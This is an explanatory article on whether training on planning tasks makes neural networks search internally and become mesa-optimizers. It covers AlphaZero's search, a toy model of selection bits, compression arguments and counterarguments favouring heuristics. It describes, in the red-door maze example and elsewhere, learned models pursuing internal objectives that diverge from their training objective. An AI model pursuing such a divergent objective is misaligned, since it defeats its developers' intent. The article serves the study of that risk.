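# Whether planning tasks lead trained networks to search internally and become mesa-optimizers

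## What it means for a trained network to search, plan or optimize

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself performs optimization. When it runs, it searches possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective it represents internally. Developers choose the training objective, but they do not directly choose the objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its search. Mesa-optimizers are a concern in AI safety because the two objectives may differ.

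Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces networks that search internally. Some argue that training on tasks that call for planning, such as chess, mazes and box-pushing puzzles, should tend to produce them, because a network that could search through plans would do well on these tasks. Others argue that training will more often produce many learned rules that give good moves without any search. The disagreement is partly factual and partly about definitions, since people on both sides have meant different things by "search", "planning" and "optimizer".

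### Optimizers, and things that somebody optimized

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization". It defines a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

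Training itself fits this definition. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, searches the space of possible parameters, the numerical weights that determine what the network computes. It adjusts them step by step to improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the loss or reward it uses to select a model the base objective. In most cases, the learned algorithm that training produces does no optimization of its own. An image classifier makes few errors because gradient descent reduced them, but when given a photograph, it only computes a label. If the learned algorithm does run a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among candidates is its mesa-objective. (*Mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*, to mean below instead of above.) "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, because of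 the algorithm it runs, and not to a smaller agent inside it.

A toy example from the same paper shows how the two objectives can differ. Every door in the training mazes is red, and the reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A network that searches for routes to doors and a network that searches for routes to red things will earn the same reward throughout training. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first network will go to the doors and the second to the red objects.

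By this definition, whether a system optimizes depends on what happens inside it, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Filan, who gives Abram Demski much of the credit for this example, uses it in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* to argue against the view that a system optimizes whatever quantity would be much lower without it. By that standard, the cap optimizes water retention, and Filan's liver optimizes Filan's bank balance, since a person without a working liver earns nothing. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for what a system appears from its behaviour to be optimizing. Everything has one, even a brick, because its objective can always be described as behaving exactly as it does.

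In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave a practical reason for looking inside networks. Many different networks can behave identically in training, so which one gradient descent produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others. To estimate how likely gradient descent is to produce an optimizer, we need to know what an optimizer looks like internally and how simple it is.

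The definition is less precise than it sounds, though. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer". They add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherently pursuing an objective, which is what they ultimately worry about. Filan had hoped for a definition that a person could check against a system's code without running it, but when reviewing the post later, knew of no one who had produced one.

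### Search that engineers write by hand

Some programs contain a search that nobody has to look for, because engineers put it there. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented, has a neural network that takes in a board position and gives out a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Around the network runs Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of imagined continuations. Its successor MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses much the same search but has to learn how moves change the position, where AlphaZero had the rules of the game. Following the breakdown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one simulation has four phases:

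1. Selection: starting from the present position, the program follows moves down the tree it has built so far.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates how good the new position is.
4. Backup: the program carries the estimate back along the path and updates the record of each move on it.

The selection phase decides where the effort goes. At each position MuZero gives every possible move *a* a score, and follows the move with the highest:

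$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average value that earlier simulations found for the move, $P_a$ is the probability the network initially gave it, $n_a$ is the number of visits to that move, $n$ is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and $c$ is a factor that starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. A move with few visits and a high probability gets a large second term, so the program tries it. As the move gets more visits, that term shrinks and the choice depends more on $Q_a$, the value found by looking ahead. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.

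A better network can reduce the amount of search a system needs. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. They explain that AlphaZero needed fewer positions because its network directed the search toward promising lines.

These programs explicitly contain every part of the 2019 definition. The candidates are branches of the tree, the objective is the predicted result of the game, and a written rule favours the better branches. Gradient descent shaped only the network that supplies the estimates. Model-free reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a network on reward without providing a model of the environment or a planner. If such a network searches, it learned to, and the search is somewhere in its weights, unlabelled. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free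 Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much of the search and the model their designers supply. AlphaZero has a handwritten search and a given model of the game, while MuZero keeps the handwritten search and learns the model. Several hybrids also learn part or all of the search procedure, and the networks at the far end start with neither a search procedure nor a model.

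Gradient descent trains AlphaZero's network to match the move probabilities that the search arrived at, so the network's first guess comes to resemble the outcome of a search. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a fully trained MuZero on Atari games with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing straight from the network, and it still performed well. They suggest that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". A policy that reproduces the results of planning in one direct computation, because the work was done during training, is called an amortized policy. Atari favours this result, since extra search added little there even at its best, whereas in Go longer searches kept improving play.

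### Two meanings of "search"

People arguing about mesa-optimization disagree about whether an amortized policy searches. Some have said that AlphaZero's network, taken on its own, plainly does, and others that it probably does not, though they may agree entirely about how the network behaves.

In the narrow sense, to search is to evaluate several candidates and return the best, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. This is close to what Demski calls selection in *Selection vs Control* (2019). The main example is simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate solution, scores it and tries again, perhaps many thousands of times. Poor candidates take up time but do no other harm, since only the final output matters. Demski contrasts this with control, where the main example is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies only once, so it cannot try a path, score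 it and take it back, and every correction changes which corrections it can make later.

Demski wrote in response to the 2019 definition, which covers selection but not control. The definition rightly excludes the bottle cap, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated ends in complicated surroundings, and it would exclude a missile that tracked its target with a simple world model and computed its course by formula. Such systems might push hard toward an outcome without comparing any alternatives. A chess program does both, because it controls the course of a real game by selecting among imagined ones. Demski offers no formal test for telling selection from control, and ends unsure whether the terms distinguish kinds of system or only ways of analysing them.

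In the broad sense, "search" means general problem solving. A search process takes a problem or an objective from a wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective, however many candidates it considers along the way. People who prefer this usage point out that enumerating options is the crudest method available, and that a person working on a hard problem may consider only a few dozen complete solutions, spending most of the effort on subproblems and analogies. That person is hardly searching in the narrow sense. The obvious objection is that the broad sense includes every way of solving anything, even a table of stored answers. The usual reply is that the method has to work across many problems, which a stored table does not.

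Four familiar procedures show where the two senses agree and where they separate.

| Procedure | How it reaches its result | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Follows one branch to its end, backs up, takes the next | Yes, a central case | Yes, though inefficient |
| A* | Extends first the route with the lowest cost so far plus estimated cost remaining | Yes, with guidance on where to look | Yes |
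| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Solves linear equations by combining rows, without trying out any solution | No | Arguably, for any problem in linear form |
| Thermostat | Compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating | No | No |

Gauss-Jordan elimination is hard to classify. It works on any system of linear equations, so it has the generality that matters for the broad sense, but it computes the answer directly, without the trial and comparison that the narrow sense requires. A very efficient planner might look much the same internally. The thermostat represents a target, the temperature on its dial, but doesn't search for anything, so representing a goal and searching are separate properties.

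In the narrow sense, internal search is a process within the network that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and keeps the better ones. This sense is easier to test for than the broad one, because investigators can look for each of those steps. The broad sense may still matter more for safety, because a network that could turn any objective into an effective plan would be a concern however few candidates it examined.

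### Planning, and how researchers look for it

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually say that an agent plans when it chooses actions by consulting an explicit world model, a representation from which it can predict the effects of actions. This definition excludes model-free networks. Bush and colleagues use a looser one. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and is influenced by them when it acts.

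A network does not plan in this sense if it maps the look of a position straight to a move, represents its upcoming moves without evaluating where they lead, or forms a plan that does not affect its output. Look-ahead is a weaker notion than planning or full search. It means that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, and it may involve only a single line of play. Even full planning is not enough for mesa-optimization, because a network can meet all three conditions without representing an objective. Whether the planners found so far represent one is a separate question.

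The main alternative to planning as an explanation of good play is that the network uses heuristics, which are learned rules for choosing an action from features of the current situation without comparing possible futures. Hubinger and colleagues observe that tic-tac-toe requires only heuristics, because following a few simple rules is enough to play it perfectly. They also describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected, with evolution as the base optimizer. A heuristic can be very elaborate, and a large network can hold a great many of them.

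A forward pass, which is one run from input to output, has a fixed number of sequential steps, set by the network's design. Any search, planning or optimization within a single pass has to fit into those steps. A recurrent network can continue a computation for longer because it carries its internal state from one step to the next.

Researchers mainly use two tools to find out what a network computes during a pass. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. For each possible answer *k*, the probe learns a list of weights $w_k$, multiplies it into the activations *g* to get a score $w_k^{\top} g$, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it cannot do much reasoning itself. Bush and colleagues also train a second probe on the raw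 input. If it does nearly as well, the network's processing has added little. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

Researchers use causal interventions to test whether a network's plans affect its actions. They change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. They may patch in values from a different input, delete a component (ablation), or add a direction that represents particular content (steering). Together, probes and interventions give fairly direct evidence of whether a network forms plans and whether those plans affect its actions. Whether the network evaluates its plans is harder to detect. Bush and colleagues look for evaluation by watching how a decoded plan changes over time, for instance whether the network drops a route that turns out to be blocked, and they describe that part of their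 evidence as qualitative.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The argument from "this task needs planning" to "this network has its own objective" involves four claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the next.

1. **Search is useful.** On some tasks a network that searched would outperform a comparable one that did not. AlphaZero and MuZero are good evidence that search helps in board games. Since engineers supplied the search, they are no evidence that training would have come up with it.
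2. **Training finds it.** Gradient descent, starting from random weights and moving by small improvements, arrives at an algorithm that delivers the advantages search would bring. A useful algorithm may exist that training never reaches.
3. **What training finds is search.** The algorithm generates and compares candidates, and is not a set of heuristics or an amortized policy that yields the same moves. Strong play alone cannot settle this, and the answer can depend on which sense of "search" one has in mind.
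4. **The search has a represented objective.** Something inside the network scores the candidates, and that something amounts to an objective in the sense of the 2019 definition. A network could instead discard bad plans by many local checks, for example that a route runs into a wall, with no single quantity that all its choices serve.

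## The argument that planning tasks reward internal search

A network behaves well because something selected good behaviour from many worse alternatives. Training can do all the selecting, or the network can do some of it each time it runs. CompCogNeuro, an online textbook on computational neuroscience, treats both as search, through ways of representing inputs in learning and through actions in planning. Hubinger and colleagues argue that on some tasks it is much more efficient to leave part of the selecting to the network, and that training on those tasks will therefore tend to produce networks that search.

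### Paying for selection in training or at run time

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so if one policy in a million is good enough for a task, picking it out takes about 20 bits. The paper hypothesizes that reaching any given level of performance in an environment requires some minimum number of bits, whichever source supplies them.

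*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that training will supply nearly all of the optimization for many networks. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it makes sense for gradient descent to do this work in advance and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics.

Hubinger and colleagues thought Go, chess and shogi favor search because these games branch at every move and a player soon reaches positions that never came up in training. A search only has to find a good move in the current position, while a heuristic has to give good moves in whatever position arises. A network that searches can also adjust to a new situation immediately, whereas training can only correct the network after it has acted. The best programs for these games had a handwritten search, which Hubinger and colleagues took as a sign that tuned heuristics alone do not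 scale to such games. They predicted that if a standard model-free agent, which has no handwritten search, ever learned to play chess well with reasonable limits on its computation, it would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search.

### The toy model

They also give the argument as a small formula. Suppose an environment consists of $N$ instances, such as different mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. Three more quantities matter:

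- $P$ is the total number of bits of selection that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits the network supplies by its own search in each instance.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits training must spend to build a network that can do $x$ bits of search.

Training spends the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits on tuning heuristics. Since no two instances have anything in common, it has to divide this tuning among all $N$ of them, and each gets $(P - f(x))/N$. The network does not have to divide its search in this way, because it can direct all $x$ bits at the instance it currently faces. If training settles on the amount of search that gives each instance the most bits in total, that amount is

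$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

where "arg max" means the value of $x$ that makes the bracket largest.

Spreading $N$ bits of tuning over $N$ instances gives each instance one bit, so one more bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training. The best amount of search, $x^{*}$, is where the next bit would take $N$ bits to build, $f'(x^{*}) = N$, unless the bits available for training run out first.

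In the simplest case, every bit of search uses the same amount of optimization power, so $f(x) = cx$, and search improves on tuning alone exactly when $N$ exceeds $c$. With $c = 50$, $P = 1000$ and 40 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 25 bits, while putting everything into search gives each 20. With 100 instances, tuning gives each 10 bits and search still gives 20.

A more realistic assumption is that each further bit of search takes more optimization than the last. If $f(x) = 10x^2$, the next bit takes $20x$ bits, so the best $x$ is $N/20$ as long as the budget allows. The table shows the bits each instance receives when $P = 1000$. The last column adds a fixed 400 bits that training must use before the network can search at all.

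| Instances ($N$) | Tuning alone | Best $x$, no fixed cost | Total with search | Total with search and the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 60.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |

With 100 instances, training uses 250 bits to build the search and 750 for tuning. Each instance gets 5 bits from search and 7.5 from tuning, for a total of 12.5, compared with 10 without search. Ten bits are enough to select the best of about 1,000 policies, and 12.5 bits the best of about 5,800. With 10 instances, search adds only a quarter of a bit to the 100 bits each instance would get without it. With 200 or more instances, all 1,000 bits go into building the search, and each instance gets 10 bits regardless of how many there are.

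The fixed overhead changes which approach does better in the middle of the range. At 100 instances, search now does worse than tuning alone, and it breaks even at about 126. A fixed overhead seems likely in practice, because a network gets little from representing its options until it can also predict and compare their results. The overhead also means that a small amount of search can be worse than none. With 150 instances, the network needs about 3.5 bits of search before it gains anything, which could be an obstacle for a training method that proceeds by small improvements.

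### Testing the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One assumption is that training settles on the best $x$, so the model can show where internal search would be useful, but it can't be evidence that gradient descent finds internal search.

The assumption that matters most for the size of the effect is that every instance needs a wholly distinct policy. Real tasks are rarely like that. Knowing that a queen is worth more than a pawn helps in almost every chess position, so training does not have to learn it separately for each one. Suppose a share $s$ of all tuning helps every instance in full, and only the rest has to be divided. Each instance then gets

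$$(P - f(x))\left(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\right) + x$$

This is the original formula with $N$ replaced by a smaller number, $1/(s + (1-s)/N)$, which can never exceed $1/s$. If a tenth of the tuning carries over, a million instances reward search no more than 10 unrelated ones would, which in the example above means a gain of at most a quarter of a bit. If only a hundredth carries over, the limit is 100 and search is worth having again. So how much search would help depends less on the number of situations an agent may face than on how far a lesson from one situation applies to the others. Defenders of the argument can reply that general lessons run out. Once a network has learned what the pieces are worth, further improvement may depend on details that differ from position to position, and the original formula would be more accurate for that part of the task.

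It is also unclear what counts as an instance. Hubinger and colleagues admit that one can divide up the same environment at several levels. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent acts partly at random, since the agent has to cope with whatever its earlier moves led to. That makes $N$ large for almost any task, but these instances all share one maze, so most of the tuning would carry over between them. Conjecture uses the point to argue that nearly all interesting training produces agents that adapt during a task, and treats whether they plan as a separate question.

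Another assumption is that $f(x)$, the amount of optimization needed to teach the network to search, does not depend on $N$. The justification is that optimization is a general procedure that works much the same way everywhere. That is plausible for comparing options, but a search also needs to know which options exist, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. If every instance had its own rules, training would have to teach the network a new world model for each. If $f(x)$ were therefore $N$ times some amount $g(x)$, the total optimization for each instance would be $P/N - g(x) + x$, and the gain from search, $x - g(x)$, would be the same for 10 instances as for 10,000. Diversity therefore favours search only when the instances differ in their details but share the rules that the search relies on.

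A small student experiment, *Lab Rotation Report*, fits this. Its recurrent networks could spend time simulating runs through a maze with a learned model of the environment. In familiar mazes, planning gave no substantial advantage over a network that did not plan. It helped in new mazes that resembled the training mazes and hurt performance in very different ones. The planning procedure was built in, so the project tests only whether planning is useful, but the result suggests that planning is most useful at moderate levels of novelty.

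The formula also puts no upper limit on $x$, though Hubinger and colleagues note that there must be one because a network's computation at run time is limited. If the network in the example could do at most 2 bits of search, each of 100 instances would get 11.6 bits instead of 12.5. With 1,000 instances, each would get just under 3 bits, which is more than the 1 bit tuning would give but not enough for a task that requires 8.

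*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, analyzes a related model that includes transfer between environments and follows training over time, without assuming that it reaches the best outcome. In this model, reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about how to earn reward, competes with "local skills" that earn reward in one environment without such reasoning. Each strategy improves with use, and learning in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In the simulations, adding environments made reward-seeking more likely to win if it had a higher average skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills. With enough environments, even a strategy that was very unlikely at the start could come to dominate.

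The post notes that much of this argument could apply equally to other patterns of reasoning that help across enough of training. Applied to search, the argument gives a more careful version of the 2019 claim, in which diversity favours search if skill at searching transfers better than heuristics do. But the post assumes that the model already uses the general strategy occasionally, so that training has something to strengthen. It also assumes that getting better at local skills does not help the general strategy, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic. That assumption would be even less realistic for search, because good heuristics make search efficient.

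### Short programs for long policies

The second argument is that a search procedure can be short and still produce complicated behaviour. This matters because some tasks need a very complicated policy, while training tends to favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training only needs to encode how to search for the policy, not the policy itself.

Their example is a single large maze. Suppose the way out passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Writing down the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a route twice as long takes 2,000. A program that explores any maze it receives, backing up at dead ends, stays the same length regardless of the maze's size. If training selected strongly enough for short programs, it might therefore produce a network that could solve every maze, even though it had trained on only one.

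This argument requires a structured environment, but not a diverse one. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest where the details vary widely but the high-level features stay the same, as in board games, where one strategy of guided tree search works in every position. A network that has to memorize labels for random noise, by contrast, has no structure to compress. The second argument therefore depends on the shared structure that weakens the first. Both would apply to a task with simple common rules where good moves depend so much on the particular case that no short list of heuristics captures them.

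Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed such a task and proved how large the gap can be. The state is a number between 0 and 1, which can be pictured as a row of binary digits. Each turn shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first. The agent can either let this happen or also flip a digit $H$ places along, which slightly reduces the reward. (Here $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and the description ignores carrying.) The agent earns a reward whenever the first digit is 1, so it should keep placing ones that will reach the front later.

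The graph of the rules for each action has at most three straight pieces, while the graph of the best policy has $2^{H+1}$, which is more than two million when $H = 20$. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many of them to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, which rules out networks of fixed depth unless they are exponentially wide. An agent that plans with the rules avoids this difficulty because it needs to represent only the rules. Partial planning also helps, because looking $k$ steps ahead and then relying on a learned estimate gives a policy with $2^k$ more pieces than the estimate has. Dong and colleagues also found the same property in a fair share of the environments they generated partly or wholly at random.

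This is good evidence that planning can compress a policy, but weaker evidence that the most compressed policy is a search. In the constructed task, the best policy is to check one digit and flip it if it would be 0. An agent can follow this very short rule without comparing any futures. The theorem doesn't rule out that a network with more layers could shift the digits along and read off the one that matters. Gauss-Jordan elimination is also a short, general method that computes the answer directly. Dong and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which the environment is much harder to represent than the value of acting in it. Parts of the state may be extremely complicated but have no effect on the reward, and a planner that modelled the whole state would be longer than a policy that ignored those parts.

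### General-purpose search

One objection to both arguments is that enumerating plans and scoring them is a very inefficient way to solve hard problems, so training would be unlikely to select it. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the researcher johnswentworth agrees that this method is inefficient but rejects the conclusion. The post uses "search" broadly to mean general problem solving.

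Its example is planning a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a store near wherever they will be, then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home and moves the trip to the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans at once, and the person never compares complete plans. A* works similarly. It finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by building on routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, rather than by ranking complete routes.

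An efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialized, so it isn't obvious how a search could be both efficient and general. johnswentworth gives two answers. One is that there are general methods for producing heuristics, of which the best understood is problem relaxation:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
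4. Use its solution as a guide to the full problem.

If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, and you can use its length to choose which corridors to try first. Heuristics also tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. "Find a free hour first" is good advice for a busy person planning nearly anything, so a network could learn a heuristic like this once and use it for many goals.

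Another claim in the argument is that training is more likely to find compact policies. If a policy depends on fewer of a network's parameters, the others can take any value, so the policy occupies more of the space that training explores. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, and each one that matters must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A policy that depends on 40 of them then occupies $10^{20}$ times as much of the space as a policy that depends on 60. A policy must be general to solve varied training problems, and it can be both general and compact by reusing a few general parts, such as a general-purpose search. Search also breaks problems into subproblems, each with its own goal. A search that accepts any goal can call itself on every subproblem, which takes far fewer parameters than a separate search for each. johnswentworth therefore expects a search module that takes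 a goal as an input, instead of one with a single goal built in.

In a comment, Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response, and that when failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure toward generality in addition to any preference for compactness. johnswentworth agreed that the post had missed this.

Ivan Vendrov, who had argued earlier that gradient descent does not select for inner search, was partly persuaded. Because there are general methods for producing heuristics, Vendrov became substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks. But Vendrov thought the advantage of recursion would apply only to recurrent networks, and still rejected the compactness argument. Training commonly includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and Vendrov thought this favours policies with small weights,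 which may not have the shortest description. Vendrov also asked why, if most parameters are free to vary, nobody could shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or more. People had managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

Lucius Bushnaq answered that a policy's region would already be very large if half the directions were free, and that free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. He also had early mathematical results suggesting that networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions, which would link small weights more closely to short descriptions. Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux if it held.

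More recent work supports the general idea of a preference for simplicity, with a qualification. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. This happened in a small grid world, where regret fell in sudden steps and a measure of the policy's complexity rose as it fell. So training does start with simple policies, but it moves to more complex ones when they earn more reward. This is equally compatible with search arriving late, as one of the more complex solutions, and with training adding one heuristic after another. A preference for short solutions would reliably favour search only over longer alternatives that performed about as well.

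### Plants, animals and people

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate both arguments with evolution. The natural world is so varied that evolution has to spread its selection across a huge number of situations. As a result, plants, which do no optimizing of their own, can have only very simple policies. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they currently perceive. Humans do this so well that they can build computers, although evolution never selected them for that ability. In the toy model, a plant is a network with $x = 0$ in an environment where $N$ is enormous.

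Their paper calls this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Evolution shows that a process that selects only for results can produce something that plans. Hubinger was more guarded on AXRP in 2021, warning that thinking too much about humans can easily mislead, since they are not machine learning models. Hubinger thought humans clearly search and plan some of the time, but that searching before every movement would take far too much computation. He therefore called humans a non-central example of mesa-optimizers. Humans remain a useful example because they are the only case we have of a training process producing something highly intelligent.

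The analogy with evolution is weakest as evidence that gradient descent would compress a policy into a search. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly. This favors compact instructions, and the instructions for a general ability to search might be compact. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it faces no such bottleneck, as Hubinger and colleagues point out.

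Part of the comparison with evolution has since become exact. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied how the traits of language models change during reinforcement learning. They recovered the Price equation from their description of the process. Biologists use this equation to relate the change in a trait to how it varies with reproductive success. Its estimates closely matched the changes in the models they trained. Training can amplify a trait that the reward does not target, if the trait tends to occur in outputs that receive higher reward. An inclination to search could spread in this way. But the equation describes how selection changes traits that are already present, and does not predict whether search would be one of them.

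### Predicting people, and restricting tasks

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that predicting people, not just playing games, may reward internal search. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them may need to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. Predicting a person's decision might even require running something similar to human judgement, including human motives. This could apply even when the task does not mention people, because modelling the people who produced the training data, such as nearly all the text that language models learn from, may be a good way to predict it.

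This is the most speculative part of the case. A network could represent someone's planning without planning its own outputs, just as a weather model represents storms without being a storm. The argument is more convincing when the desired output comes from human deliberation, as a legal judgment does, because reproducing that deliberation may be the easiest way to get the answer right.

If diverse tasks encourage search, making tasks narrower is one way to discourage it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialized AI services that together do what a general system would do, an idea they take from Eric Drexler. In the toy model, this reduces $N$ for each network. By their own account, the suggestion has two weaknesses. The single-maze example implies that even a very narrow task could produce a general search if the pressure toward short programs were strong enough, and a narrow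 service may still need to model people. They also mention supplying a handwritten search, which reduces the benefit of learning one. Developers of large language models have mostly chosen breadth instead, training single models on data about almost everything.

### Whether planning tasks "inherently" benefit from search

Hubinger and colleagues began by claiming only that some tasks benefit from mesa-optimizers more than others. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Institutional AI*, a paper about governing groups of AI agents. They list compression, diversity and task complexity as pressures that together make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. On task complexity, they write that a task requiring planning or strategic reasoning "inherently benefits from internal search processes". They offer no new evidence for this and cite a single earlier work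 for all three pressures.

Some tasks do inherently reward search. One example is a game that begins with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a computer then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled value with no known pattern. The player wins if the final string begins with a binary 1. No known feature of the string distinguishes a good letter from a bad one, so no amount of training on past games would provide a useful heuristic. A player who does not compute ahead wins about half the time, while one who tries enough of the 1,024 possible sequences will almost certainly find one that wins.

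Most tasks that people would describe as requiring planning, by contrast, have regularities that a network can learn instead of searching. Such regularities are why experienced chess players see good moves at a glance. The video game Dota 2 seems to demand a lot of strategy, and OpenAI trained a system, OpenAI Five, that played it at a roughly professional level. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five was mostly assorted heuristics and did little search. If he is right, high-level strategic play did not require much internal search.

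The toy model does not support the word "inherently" either. In the model, the benefit of search is negligible at 10 instances, large at 1,000, and negative in between if search has a high enough fixed overhead. The benefit also shrinks as more of what the network learns in one situation applies to others. Pierucci and colleagues also write that a direct encoding of the policy would need exponentially more parameters. Dong and colleagues proved something close to that, but for an environment they had constructed and for networks of fixed depth. The arguments do support the conditional claim that search is likely to be useful where situations are mostly new, the rules behind them are stable and easy to learn, good actions depend heavily on the details, and the network has enough computation at run time to look ahead.

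## The argument that training favours heuristics over search

A network can do only a limited amount of computation before each decision. Ivan Vendrov's 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this limit undermines the case for internal search, using "search" in the narrow sense. Comparing many candidates takes time and memory that the network could have used to run a better direct policy. Vendrov therefore expects that on most realistic tasks training will produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

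### Short programs and fast programs

Vendrov argues that a programmer usually wants the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because programmers' time costs far more than computers' time. If computation were free, Vendrov claims, that program would usually be a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent instead looks for the parameters that give the best approximate solution in a network whose size is already fixed. In Vendrov's illustration, the network performs at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

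The length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$ is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ computes } f\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Running time does not appear in this definition. A program that finishes in a millisecond and one that would outlast the universe can have the same length.

Vendrov's example of a short, slow program is bogosort, a joke method for sorting a list:

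1. Shuffle the list.
2. If it is in order, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Bogosort is a search in the narrow sense, because it generates candidate orders, tests them and keeps the first that passes. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders, so bogosort needs about that many shuffles on average to sort them. If it had to stop after 50 shuffles, it would sort roughly one such list in 73,000.

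A sorting network, by contrast, is a fixed list of pairs of positions. For each pair, the program compares the two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For ten numbers, 29 comparisons are enough, and since some can happen at the same time, they take eight steps. The list of pairs is longer than the bogosort program and works only for up to ten numbers, but it would fit easily into a neural network with 50 steps. It also never tries out an order to see whether it is right.

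The budget argument is weaker when a network has more layers than its heuristics can use. Gradient descent does not reward a network for finishing early, so a search can run in the spare layers without taking computation from the heuristics. The argument applies best to tasks where better heuristics could use all the available computation.

Vendrov also makes two exceptions. On tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes, a direct policy has little advantage, and a preference for simple solutions could tip training toward search. The argument also does not rule out that training might produce control in the sense of *Selection vs Control*, which steers toward a target without comparing plans.

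### Whether small weights mean short programs

The usual reply is that large networks have a bias toward simplicity, since they generalize even when they have enough parameters to memorize their training data. Vendrov attributes this to weight decay, so the reply depends on whether small weights and short programs are roughly the same thing, which was the central question in the exchange with Bushnaq.

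For one kind of network they are. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layers over and over until they decide to stop. The proof covers networks whose weights are whole multiples of some fixed step. Measure each weight in these steps, ignore its sign, raise it to a chosen power and add up the results. If $W(f)$ is the smallest total with which any such network can compute $f$, then

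$$W(f) \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

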